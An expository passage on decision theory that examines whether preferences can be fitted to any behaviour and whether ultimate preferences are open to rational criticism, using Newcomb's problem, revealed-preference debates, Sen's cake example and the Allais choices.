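# Arational preferences: whether preferences can be fitted to any behaviour, and whether ultimate preferences can be judged rational

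## The question and the ideas it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences and beliefs combine to make one choice more rational than another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers also use it in reverse, to work out from an agent's behaviour which preferences would make sense of it. This raises two questions. Can an observer always find preferences that fit, however odd the behaviour? And if the preferences fit, can anyone still criticise the agent for having them? An *arational* preference is one that is not open to rational criticism, so it is neither rational nor irrational.

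### Newcomb's problem

Both questions come up in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would take both. The predictor makes its forecast and either fills the closed box or leaves it empty before you choose.

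| | Predictor foresaw "closed box only" | Predictor foresaw "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Nozick went through letters from *Scientific American* readers for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) and reported that 89 of the first 148 writers favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up.

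Suppose you watch a stranger take only the closed box. You can't tell from this act alone why she did it. She may want money as much as anyone but reason differently about how to get it. She may reason just as people who take both boxes do but want something besides money, such as not to look greedy. Or she may hold an unusual belief, for instance that her choice now causes the box to have been filled earlier.

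The letters to the magazine show how hard it is to tell. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that the two camps merely differed in how much they valued various sums of money. Nozick answered that such people need not choose differently among ordinary gambles for money, which are how one would measure the supposed difference. By contrast, Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, fully expecting to lose the million. To an observer, he would seem to want the extra $1,000, though it had almost nothing to do with his choice.

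Textbooks rule out these possibilities by stipulation. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks what you should do assuming that you want as much money as possible and have no other relevant desires. This is acceptable in a puzzle about reasoning, but an observer of a real chooser can't stipulate the chooser's desires, because they are part of what the observer is trying to find out.

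### Acts, states, outcomes and utility

An *act* is something the agent can do, here taking one box or two. A *state* is a fact outside the agent's control that determines the result of each act, here what the predictor foresaw. An *outcome* is what results from an act and a state together, and it has to include everything that matters to the agent. Schwarz's chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* illustrates this with two prisoners, each deciding whether to confess. If you care only about your own sentence, a table of your own years in prison is enough. If you also care about your partner, the table must list your partner's years too, and confessing may no longer be the obvious choice. By the same standard, the table of dollars above misdescribes Asimov's problem, because his bottom row should mention the gesture as well as the money.

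To *prefer* one thing to another is, at minimum, to rank it as more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from roughly this definition, which leaves open whether the ranking is a state of mind or only a pattern in the agent's choices.

*Utility* is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The same encyclopedia entry explains the measurement with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the chances until you like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-in-four chance, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the ratios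 between the gaps are not. The procedure also works when the prizes aren't money and the agent isn't selfish.

A *decision rule* turns beliefs and preferences into a choice. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that would produce it:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · u(A, Sᵢ)

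Here P(Sᵢ) is the probability the agent assigns to state Sᵢ, and u(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of the outcome of act A in that state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. If living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has a utility of 100, then living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home.

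### The causal and the evidential rule

The formula works for the boat because moving aboard has no bearing on whether the hull is sound. It goes wrong when acts and states are connected. In Schwarz's textbook, a student notices that not studying is more fun whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. If she gives herself a 90 per cent chance of passing with study and a 20 per cent chance without it, the formula has to use a different probability of passing for each act.

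The probabilities of the states can change with the act in two ways. We can ask how likely each state is *given* that she performs the act, or how likely it is that the state *would* obtain if she performed it. The two methods agree in the student's case, but Nozick gave a case in which they give different answers. A man does not know which of two men is his father, and one of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also brings a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice gives him evidence about which man is his father but has no effect on which man it is.

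*Evidential decision theory* weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent chooses the act:

EUₑ(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A, Sᵢ)

*Causal decision theory* weighs them by what the act would bring about. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made public in 1978, the formula is

EU꜀(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · u(A, Sᵢ)

where A □→ Sᵢ stands for "if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several other versions, which give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. For an agent who wants only money, and values it in proportion to the amount, the evidential rule favours the closed box alone, because taking it is strong evidence of a million inside. The causal rule favours both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can alter the contents. Philosophers have argued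 for more than fifty years about which rule is correct, and they have not settled it.

The formulas sharpen the question about the stranger. If she follows the causal rule and cares only about having more money rather than less, she takes both boxes, however steeply or gently her utility rises with each dollar. So Riker's suggestion cannot explain a causal reasoner who leaves the $1,000 behind. Either she follows another rule, or she believes something odd about the boxes, or she wants something that the table of dollars leaves out. (His suggestion does better with people who take both. Someone who follows the evidential rule but badly needs exactly $1,000, and has little use for more, may take both boxes too.)

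### What a representation theorem proves

A *representation theorem* derives utilities from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in 1944. It applies to an agent whose preferences among lotteries are complete (it can compare any two) and transitive (if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C), and meet two further conditions on how preferences respond to chances. For any such agent, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage began with preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on uncertain states, and showed that preferences meeting his conditions yield a probability function as well as a utility function. It seems that an observer who knew enough of an agent's preferences could infer both what it wants and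 what it believes.

The theorems cover only preferences that meet their conditions. If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. When preferences do meet the conditions, the theorems show only that the agent chooses *as if* maximising expected utility with the assigned numbers. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory describes a person, muddled about bets, who bets as if heads had a probability of 60 per cent, although past tosses have led him to put it at 40 per cent. The probability recovered from his bets therefore differs from his own estimate. Nor does a representation theorem by itself reveal which decision rule an agent follows. James Joyce proved a very general one in 1999 that yields the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how one interprets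 its probabilities.

### Ultimate preferences

Most preferences depend on other preferences. Someone who wants to give his sister penicillin wants to do so because he expects it to save her life, and he would stop wanting to if he learned that she was allergic. That preference is *instrumental*. His preference that she live is *ultimate* if he holds it for its own sake and not as a means to something else he wants.

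In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses the penicillin case, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against defining an ultimate preference as one that holds whatever the consequences. The brother would not save his sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, because other things he cares about would outweigh her life, but he still does not want her alive merely as a means. A better test is whether new information changes the preference. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), describe the standard picture, on which an agent's "fundamental" preferences concern fully specified outcomes and do not respond to beliefs. Only preferences among uncertain prospects change as the agent learns what is likely to lead to what.

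On that picture, a bad instrumental preference is easy to criticise because, as in the example, the penicillin will not work and the brother had the evidence to know it. An ultimate preference can't be criticised in this way. Philosophers trace to David Hume the view that ultimate preferences are therefore arational, much like a person's height, which they may regret but which involves no error in reasoning.

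### Two claims

In decision theory, to *rationalise* a behaviour is to supply preferences, and beliefs where needed, that make it the best available option under a stated decision rule. The *fitting claim* is that for any behaviour there are preferences that rationalise it. The *arationality claim* is that nobody can rationally criticise an ultimate preference.

The claim that preferences can be fitted to any behaviour has a version that is true but useless. If an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, its options are all equally good, so total indifference fits anything it does. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes a similar but stranger case, an agent whose only basic desire is *not* to maximise expected utility and who is certain of this about itself. Arguably, all of this agent's options are always equally good by its own lights, so it maximises expected utility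 whatever it does. The version worth arguing about requires preferences that rank the chosen act above the alternatives.

Even that version does not entail the arationality claim. Suppose a woman burns her savings and an observer credits her with an ultimate preference for ash over banknotes. The preference fits her behaviour, since burning the notes was the best way to satisfy it. Someone who thinks some ends are foolish in themselves can accept all of this and still call the preference foolish. Thoma notes that for people who hold this view of ends, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality.

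Even if no ultimate preference can be criticised as irrational, it doesn't follow that preferences can be fitted to any behaviour. Suppose a collector cares only about which of three paintings he owns and how much money he has, and always prefers more money. He pays $10 to swap the first painting for the second, $10 to swap the second for the third, and $10 to swap the third for the first. He learns nothing new and his tastes stay the same. He ends up with the painting he started with and $30 less. If each swap was an improvement, he must prefer this to his starting position, which contradicts his preference for more money. So no preferences of this kind fit all three swaps, and we can call the collector irrational without criticising his taste in art or his love of money.

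If we drop the restriction on what he may care about, some preference will make the three swaps his best course. He may enjoy swapping, or he may regard a painting he has won back as different from one he never gave up. By the arationality claim, nobody may object to that preference. The same two steps can defend any behaviour. A critic could still object to an agent's beliefs, but an interpreter who is free to attribute any preferences need not attribute strange beliefs. So if both claims hold without limit, no behaviour is irrational. As Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*, the drawback is that a norm nobody can violate has no force.

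Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. It may mean that there must be *some* utility function whose expectation you maximise, or that you should maximise the expectation of the one you actually have. The fitting claim concerns only whether there are preferences that match a person's behaviour, not whether the person has them. If the collector is dismayed to find himself $30 poorer, that is some evidence that he was not paying for the pleasure of swapping, even though a love of swapping would have fitted everything he did.

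### The interpreter's steps

Anyone who attributes preferences to an agent, or has to judge such an attribution, therefore has to make several decisions in order, because the early ones limit the later ones. The interpreter first decides what a preference is, and so whether anything besides choices could count as evidence of one. The interpreter then decides what outcomes the stranger at the boxes might have cared about, and how finely outcomes can be distinguished before any choice would fit some set of preferences. Her choices can then be tested for consistency. If they pass, the interpreter still has to separate what she wants from what she believes about the predictor, and then from the rule by which she decides.

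A designer who wants an agent to take only the closed box works in the opposite direction, starting from the behaviour and choosing preferences that produce it. In both cases, the last step is to ask whether the agent's ultimate preferences can be criticised, either because they clash with its other attitudes or because of what they are preferences for.

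## Deciding what "preference" means

An observer who says that the stranger at the boxes prefers to take only the closed box may be describing a pattern in what she chooses or would choose. This is the *behavioural interpretation* of preference. On the *mentalist interpretation*, he is describing a state of mind that helped cause her choice. What it means to say that preferences can be fitted to any behaviour depends on the interpretation. If preferring an option just is choosing it, everyone must have preferences that match what they do. But people may act without having the matching state of mind, so on the mentalist interpretation an attribution can fit everything the stranger did and still be wrong.

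### Preference as choice

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts Vilfredo Pareto's objection that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, with no reference to states of mind. He replaced utility with a condition on choices, which is roughly that someone who takes one bundle of goods when another is available will not take the other on a different occasion when both are available. Samuelson derived much of the existing theory of demand from this condition, and Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 from a stronger one. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up giving economists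 the tools to derive utility functions from choice data.

"Revealed preference" has since come to mean several things. An economist who uses the term may mean that choices are the only evidence economists should use, or that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that the first view does not imply the second. The word "revealed" itself suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

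The best argument for the stronger view is that it is safe and general. Economists mostly have choice data, and if preferences are choices, they don't have to infer one from the other and risk getting it wrong. The view also applies whether a choice came from long thought, habit or impulse. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours.

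People make too few actual choices to account for all their preferences. They have preferences between lottery prizes, or between versions of Paradise, that they will never get to choose between. Treating preferences as choices also makes it hard to explain choices by preferences, because "I ordered the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" would mean "I ordered it because I ordered it". The economist Ian Little replied in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, although the map-maker used only the terrain to draw it. But this kind of explanation is limited, since it places one choice in a pattern without identifying what produced the pattern.

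An obvious repair is the dispositional reading, on which you prefer X to Y if you *would* choose X when offered both. Thoma describes herself drinking coffee on ordinary mornings, because she likes the taste, and tea before an important meeting, because it is easier on her nerves. Beck imagines an observer who sees her only on ordinary mornings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice this observer has seen, but it is wrong about what she would do before a meeting. The dispositional reading allows for preferences between options nobody has yet offered, and it supports predictions. But the observer is less safe from error, because he now has to infer the dispositions from a limited record.

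### Romeo's beliefs

The main objection to both behavioural readings is that choice depends on belief as well as preference. Daniel Hausman illustrates this in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but she has only taken a potion that imitates death, and he could have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is plainly false.

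Adding hypothetical choices does not help, since Romeo would drink the poison whenever he had the same false belief. His choice depended on both what he wanted and what he thought his options were. A man who knew that Juliet was alive and wanted to escape her might have drunk the same poison. So a choice reveals a preference only to an observer who knows what the chooser believes. In a milder case from Beck, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam does at the next meal. Hausman had already concluded, in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had mistaken a reasonable concern that economic theories be testable for a ban on mentioning subjective states.

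A behaviourist can reply by describing the options as Romeo saw them. On that description, he chose death over living without Juliet, and he did have that preference. Thoma accepts this much reference to mental states. In another paper of 2021, she proposed that the description of an option should match the agent's beliefs and include any feature if believing it present or absent would change the choice. The observer then needs to know the agent's beliefs but, she argues, not the agent's motives.

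Beck disputes this. The straightforward reason why a feature changes someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an observer who applies Thoma's test is collecting facts about motives under another name. This seems right about what the test picks out, although an observer could discover *that* a feature makes a difference without knowing why. Thoma's reply does deal with Romeo, but at the price of Samuelson's original ambition, since choices alone no longer settle what anyone prefers. (Whether an observer could recover both beliefs and wants from behaviour is a further problem.)

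### Preference as an overall evaluation

Hausman proposes that a preference is a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It ranks one option against another, from the agent's point of view, in light of everything the agent considers relevant. Suppose you would enjoy the opera more than an evening with a sick friend, but you judge that visiting the friend is better, all things considered. In Hausman's sense, you prefer the visit.

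This is close to what people ordinarily mean when they cite a preference to explain someone's action. Hausman (2023), in a reply to critics, maintains that the theory of rational choice reformulates everyday explanations. Preferences of this kind can also cause choices. For example, Romeo took poison because he judged death better than life without Juliet and believed that she was dead.

The difficulty is that this requires a great deal of evaluation. The standard theory assumes that an agent can rank any two options, and Hausman himself admits that doing so would be a remarkable intellectual achievement. Amartya Sen once told his listeners that he doubted they had chosen their chairs by weighing the pros and cons of every vacant one. He took this to count against the behavioural reading, which would credit them with preferences they had never formed. Thoma draws the opposite lesson, arguing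 that taking a chair without much thought can be intentional and sensible, so a theory of choice that did not apply to it would be needlessly narrow.

### Preference as a role

Dietrich and List defend a mentalist reading that requires less of the agent. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences motivate it to act. According to *functionalism*, any state that plays one of these roles is a belief or a preference, whatever it is made of and whether or not the agent is aware of it. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing one of these roles is good evidence that a state is a belief or a preference.

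They start from the fact that the best available theories of economic decision-making all contain something in the role of preferences. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists accept electrons for this reason, though nobody observes one directly. Economics is a normal science, they argue, so economists should accept that preferences are real. A critic who agrees that the theories are good has to explain why economists should treat preferences as only a convenient device.

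Dietrich and List use an example of Sen's to show that the issue matters in practice. A dinner guest who takes the larger apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. He may care about which apple is the biggest on offer, or follow a rule of politeness, or want his host's approval. All these explanations predict the same choices at this table, but they predict different truthful answers if he were asked, and perhaps different behaviour elsewhere. So Dietrich and List argue that there can be a fact about which explanation is correct even when his choices don't settle it.

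Clarke (2020) objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist hypotheses collapse into hypotheses about dispositions to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. If a preference is whatever leads from given circumstances and beliefs to given choices, then saying that the guest has one may only describe how he would choose. Dietrich and List can point to what the guest would say about his reasons, but speaking is behaviour too, so this answer may only widen the range of dispositions being described.

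The functionalist reading also affects which agents have preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes humans, whose preferences are states of mind, from machines, plants and institutions, whose preferences an observer can only reconstruct from their choices. For a functionalist, whether a machine or an institution has preferences depends on whether something in it plays the role of a preference.

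### Coffee, tea and everyday psychology

Mentalists often appeal to David Lewis's 1974 remark that decision theory is "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Thoma disagrees, and thinks that even people who want everyday explanations of behaviour should interpret decision theory's preferences behaviourally.

Her argument depends on what the objects of preference are. If the outcomes in a model are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices on the two mornings contradict each other. To make them consistent, the modeller has to include in each outcome whether she has a meeting, how much caffeine the drink contains, whether she is late and whether she is using up her flatmate's coffee. The model's preferences are then between these long descriptions, whereas everyday explanations mention much simpler things, such as the taste of coffee or the wish to stay calm.

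Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to the long descriptions. For example, on an ordinary morning a tired woman thinks only of delicious coffee and makes some. She acts intentionally, for a reason, and in a way that serves her desires on balance. If there had been a meeting, she would have thought of it and made tea. Her choices are consistent, although she has never compared the two complete outcomes.

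Such a comparison would not explain very much either. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card for another and, when an adult asks why, answers "because I preferred it". The adult wanted to know what the child liked about the card, perhaps that it was prettier or completed a set. An observer can work this out by looking for what the chosen cards have in common, without supposing that the child first formed an overall preference and then acted on it. Thoma therefore concludes that the behavioural reading explains as much as the mentalist one and applies to more people.

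Beck replies on behalf of functionalism that economic theory, rather than everyday psychology, could determine what role a preference plays. The woman's preference might then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it. Attributing this preference to her is informative because it rules out any mechanism that would lead her to choose coffee every day.

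Thoma's argument is strong against the view that preferences are verdicts people consciously reach, and weaker against Beck's kind of functionalism. Either way, an interpreter cannot assume that the preferences in a successful model are the agent's reasons. This also matters for the arationality claim, because the model's preferences do not include what the woman wants for its own sake. She might want the taste of coffee or a calm mind, and an observer has to infer such wants from the preferences the model does include.

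### Guiding, assessing and explaining

People use decision theory to make their own decisions, to assess other people's, and to explain or predict behaviour. José Luis Bermúdez argued that no single way of specifying the theory works for all these purposes, partly because of what "preference" means. Buchak (2009) explains his reasoning in her review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*.

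If preference is simply choice, someone deliberating can still use the theory to keep her preferences consistent. But a critic cannot use it to fault what she does in a new situation, because her earlier choices do not restrict the new one. Nor can anyone use it to explain what caused her to choose.

We could instead count only *considered* preferences, those on which a person's choices agree with what she says she prefers. When the two disagree, she has to decide which to endorse. But for that she needs considered preferences about which to endorse, and so on without end.

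A third proposal replaces preference with what is objectively better. This gives the critic a standard for judging new choices. But the agent can act only on what she *believes* to be better, so the standard neither guides her nor explains what she does.

Bermúdez concludes that decision theory cannot properly serve even one of these purposes, because they are connected. On his view, we ought to bring our beliefs and values into line with the theory only because we deliberate with them, so a theory that can't guide deliberation gives us no basis for assessing anyone.

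Buchak mostly accepts that no single version does everything, but she is less convinced by this last step. Bermúdez argued for separating assessment from guidance on the grounds that critics rely on facts the agent can't use in deliberating. If that is so, the authority of their assessments can't come from usefulness in deliberation. She finds it more plausible that a theory can be a standard of assessment without being a guide. The alternative is to assess agents only on what they do with the facts available to them.

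In *Rational Causes*, a doctoral thesis on preference in the social sciences, Grüne likewise recommends different theories of preference for different functions. If this is right, attributing a preference to the stranger in order to predict her next choice does not yet provide a basis for judging whether that choice is reasonable.

### Causal and evidential preference

An interpreter who has settled all this must still decide what kind of comparison a preference is. According to Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, to prefer X to Y *causally* is to judge that things would go better if X were true than if Y were. To prefer X to Y *evidentially* is to judge that things are better supposing that X is in fact true than supposing that Y is. In Newcomb's problem, someone who cares only about money can evidentially prefer taking the closed box alone and causally prefer taking both without contradicting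 herself, because the two preferences are different comparisons.

The two kinds of preference coincide when the things compared are specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. If she cares only about money, she prefers, in both senses, leaving with a million dollars to leaving with a thousand. So the ambiguity affects preferences between acts, but not ultimate preferences between fully described outcomes.

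Schwarz adds that choices may not reveal causal preferences either, even if the agent follows causal decision theory. He imagines three options and a reliable predictor, with these utilities:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

B is worth one less than A if the predictor foresaw A or B, and ten more if it foresaw C. An agent therefore causally prefers B to A if she thinks the probability that the predictor foresaw C is above 1/11. But as she inclines towards B, she gains evidence that the predictor foresaw B, in which case A is worth more. If she inclines towards C, B is worth more. Only A is stable, because once she is certain that the predictor foresaw A, no other option is worth more. A rational agent will therefore choose A in the end, even if she causally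 preferred B at first. At most, her choice reveals a third kind of preference, the one she has after deliberating. Schwarz does not know whether an observer could recover her utilities and probabilities from it.

### The fitting claim under each meaning

On a behavioural reading, having a preference is just a matter of how one chooses, so preferences that fit all the relevant choices are the agent's own, but on a mentalist reading they may not be. For example, drinking the poison would have been a good choice for someone who hated Juliet, but that was not why Romeo drank it. The table below concerns the preferences the agent actually has. "True under conditions" means the claim holds for behaviour that meets the stated condition, and "false" means even perfectly consistent behaviour may have no such preference behind it.

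| What a preference is | "Any behaviour can be rationalised" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An actual choice | Trivially true of one choice, true of several under conditions | To choose an option is to prefer it, so even Romeo preferred death to eloping. Several choices must also be consistent, which depends on how the observer describes the options. Coffee one day and tea the next conflict only if the description omits the meeting. |
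| A disposition to choose | True under conditions | Choices the agent has not yet faced must be consistent too. A collector who would pay to trade three paintings in a circle has no consistent ranking of paintings and money, even if he has made only one trade. |
| A total comparative evaluation | False | People can choose consistently without ever having compared their options overall, like the tired woman making coffee. |
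| A state that plays the role of a preference | True under conditions | A good theory of the agent's behaviour must include preferences that lead to the act. Where several sets of preferences would do so, as with the polite guest, the observer may pick the wrong one. |

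## Describing outcomes so that any choice maximises utility

The collector who paid to swap three paintings in a circle looked irrational only because the observer assumed he cared about nothing except his money and which painting he owned. An observer who describes outcomes in more detail can attribute more kinds of preference to him. With no limit on the detail, the observer can use a single method to find preferences that fit any behaviour.

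### Utility over whole histories

The recipe begins by making outcomes as detailed as they can be. Let an outcome be a *history*, a complete record of everything the agent does and everything that happens around it, from beginning to end. Next, list what the agent does in every situation it could meet, where a situation is the history up to that moment. People who design artificial agents call such a list a *policy*. Then assign a utility to each history h:

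U(h) = 1 if, at every point in h, the agent does what its policy specifies there

U(h) = 0 otherwise

The proof that the agent's behaviour maximises expected utility takes two lines:

1. If the agent follows its policy, the resulting history has utility 1 whatever the state of the world, so following the policy has an expected utility of 1.
2. No history has a utility above 1, so no other behaviour does better, and any behaviour with some chance of departing from the policy does worse.

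Unlike total indifference, then, this utility function ranks the chosen act above the others.

For the stranger at Newcomb's boxes, the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to taking only the closed box and 0 to taking both, whatever the predictor foresaw. Since the utility of each act is now the same in every state, her choice comes out best under both the causal and the evidential rule. The observer doesn't need to know which rule she follows or what she believes about the predictor. He could use the same recipe to fit any other act, such as setting fire to both boxes.

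*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version of this result that also covers agents who sometimes choose at random. The proof assigns a numerical *reward* to each step the agent takes, and a policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward. The reward is 0 for any act that the agent's policy might select in that situation and −1 for any other act. The agent always receives 0, the highest possible reward, so its policy is optimal. If the policy never chooses at random, it is the only optimal one. If the agent tosses a coin each morning to choose between coffee and tea, these rewards fit its behaviour, but they would equally fit an agent that always drank coffee.

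Giving the agent one point for every step that matches its policy can fail to make that policy optimal. For example, a machine's policy might be to switch itself off at noon, but to keep running if it ever missed that moment. Switching off would earn it one last point. If it stayed on, it would miss that point but earn many more for later steps that matched its policy. Giving 0 for each matching step and −1 for each departure avoids this problem, because departing from the policy can never raise the total. Giving a single score to the whole history also avoids it.

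A designer can also start from the desired behaviour and define a reward function to fit it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) begins with the set of histories in which an artificial agent behaves as its user intends. If the set is not empty, a suitable reward function exists, such as one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. This does not show that a system could represent the function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

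### The polite guest

Interpreters can often make puzzling choices consistent by adding one detail that the agent plausibly cares about, so they rarely need anything as crude as whole histories. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a case of Amartya Sen's that resembles the story of the guest and the apples. A guest is offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and takes the medium one. On another occasion, he is offered only the small and the medium slice, and takes the small one.

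These choices break a condition that Sen called property α. If someone chooses an option from a set, he should still choose it after we remove some of the options he rejected. The guest rejected the large slice, yet he switches from the medium slice to the small one when the large one is removed. No ranking of the three slices can account for this, because he would have to rank the medium slice above the small one to make the first choice and below it to make the second.

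Now suppose the guest likes cake but hates to be seen taking the biggest piece. We can give the slices a value of 1, 2 and 3 for their size, and subtract 5 from whichever slice is the largest on the plate:

| | Three slices on the plate | Two slices on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Take the small slice | 1 | 1 |
| Take the medium slice | 2 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Take the large slice | 3 − 5 = −2 | not available |

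He now does best by taking the medium slice from the first plate and the small slice from the second. The medium slice now counts as two different options, one with a larger slice left behind and one that is the largest on the plate. Only the second plate has the latter option, so it is no longer the first plate with something removed. Property α therefore does not apply to the two choices, and they cannot violate it.

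We could instead name the slices by rank. The guest then chooses "the next-to-largest" from a plate of three and again from a plate of two. Baccelli and Mongin write that after this renaming, too, the condition holds only because there is nothing to compare. That seems wrong, because the plate of three contains both options from the plate of two, "largest" and "next-to-largest", as well as "smallest". The condition therefore does apply, and the guest satisfies it.

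In another example of Sen's, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is to stay at home. When the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. As before, adding an unwanted option reverses the choice between the other two. She changes her choice because of what she has learned about her host, rather than because of a rule of manners. The repair is similar, since tea with someone who has just offered her cocaine is a different outcome from tea with someone who has not.

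Sen used these cases to argue, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He was not trying to rescue property α. In the table above, the guest's choices are consistent if he wants to avoid looking greedy and inconsistent if he cares only about cake, and the two choices alone don't show which is true.

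### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published a harder case in 1953, in which the options involve chance. A person makes two choices, with prizes in millions of French francs:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with a chance of 10%, 100 with a chance of 89%, nothing with a chance of 1% |
| Second choice | 100 with a chance of 11%, otherwise nothing | 500 with a chance of 10%, otherwise nothing |

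Many people choose A in the first choice and B in the second. Allais thought this reasonable. When 100 million francs is certain, even a small risk of ending up with nothing seems worth avoiding. In the second choice, a person will probably get nothing either way, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function for money fits both choices. Writing u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs, the first choice requires

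u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

The second choice requires

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

The two results contradict each other whatever value the person places on each sum. So being very cautious about money, or very keen on the top prize, cannot explain the pattern.

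It is easier to see what has gone wrong if we imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered balls:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, B | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for A and B. If we ignore that column, the two choices are identical. One condition of Savage's representation theorem is that a column that is the same for both options should not affect the choice between them.

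The redescription concerns ball 11. Someone who chose B the first time and draws this ball has given up a certain fortune and has nothing to show for it. Someone who chose B the second time and draws it also has nothing, but she would most likely have had nothing anyway. If the first person would feel much worse, we can treat "nothing, after giving up a certainty" as an outcome of its own. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

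| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| 100 million francs | 1 |
| 500 million francs | 1.2 |
| Nothing, after giving up a certainty | −2 |

In the first choice, A has an expected utility of 1, and B has 0.10 · 1.2 + 0.89 · 1 + 0.01 · (−2) = 0.99. In the second choice, A has 0.11 · 1 = 0.11, and B has 0.10 · 1.2 = 0.12. A has the higher expected utility in the first choice and B in the second, so the person maximises expected utility both times.

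How bad the new outcome has to be depends on the value of the top prize. If 500 million francs has a utility of 1.2, the new outcome's utility must be below −1, so the regret has to outweigh the whole difference between nothing and 100 million francs. If 500 million francs has a utility of 1.11, anything below −0.1 is enough. So an observer who thinks the chooser would feel only mild regret can still fit both choices, if 500 million francs is worth only slightly more to her than 100 million.

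The statistician Howard Raiffa considered this sort of answer in 1968 without endorsing it. Baccelli and Mongin quote his complaint that its flexibility has a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero".

### Shah's argument about goals

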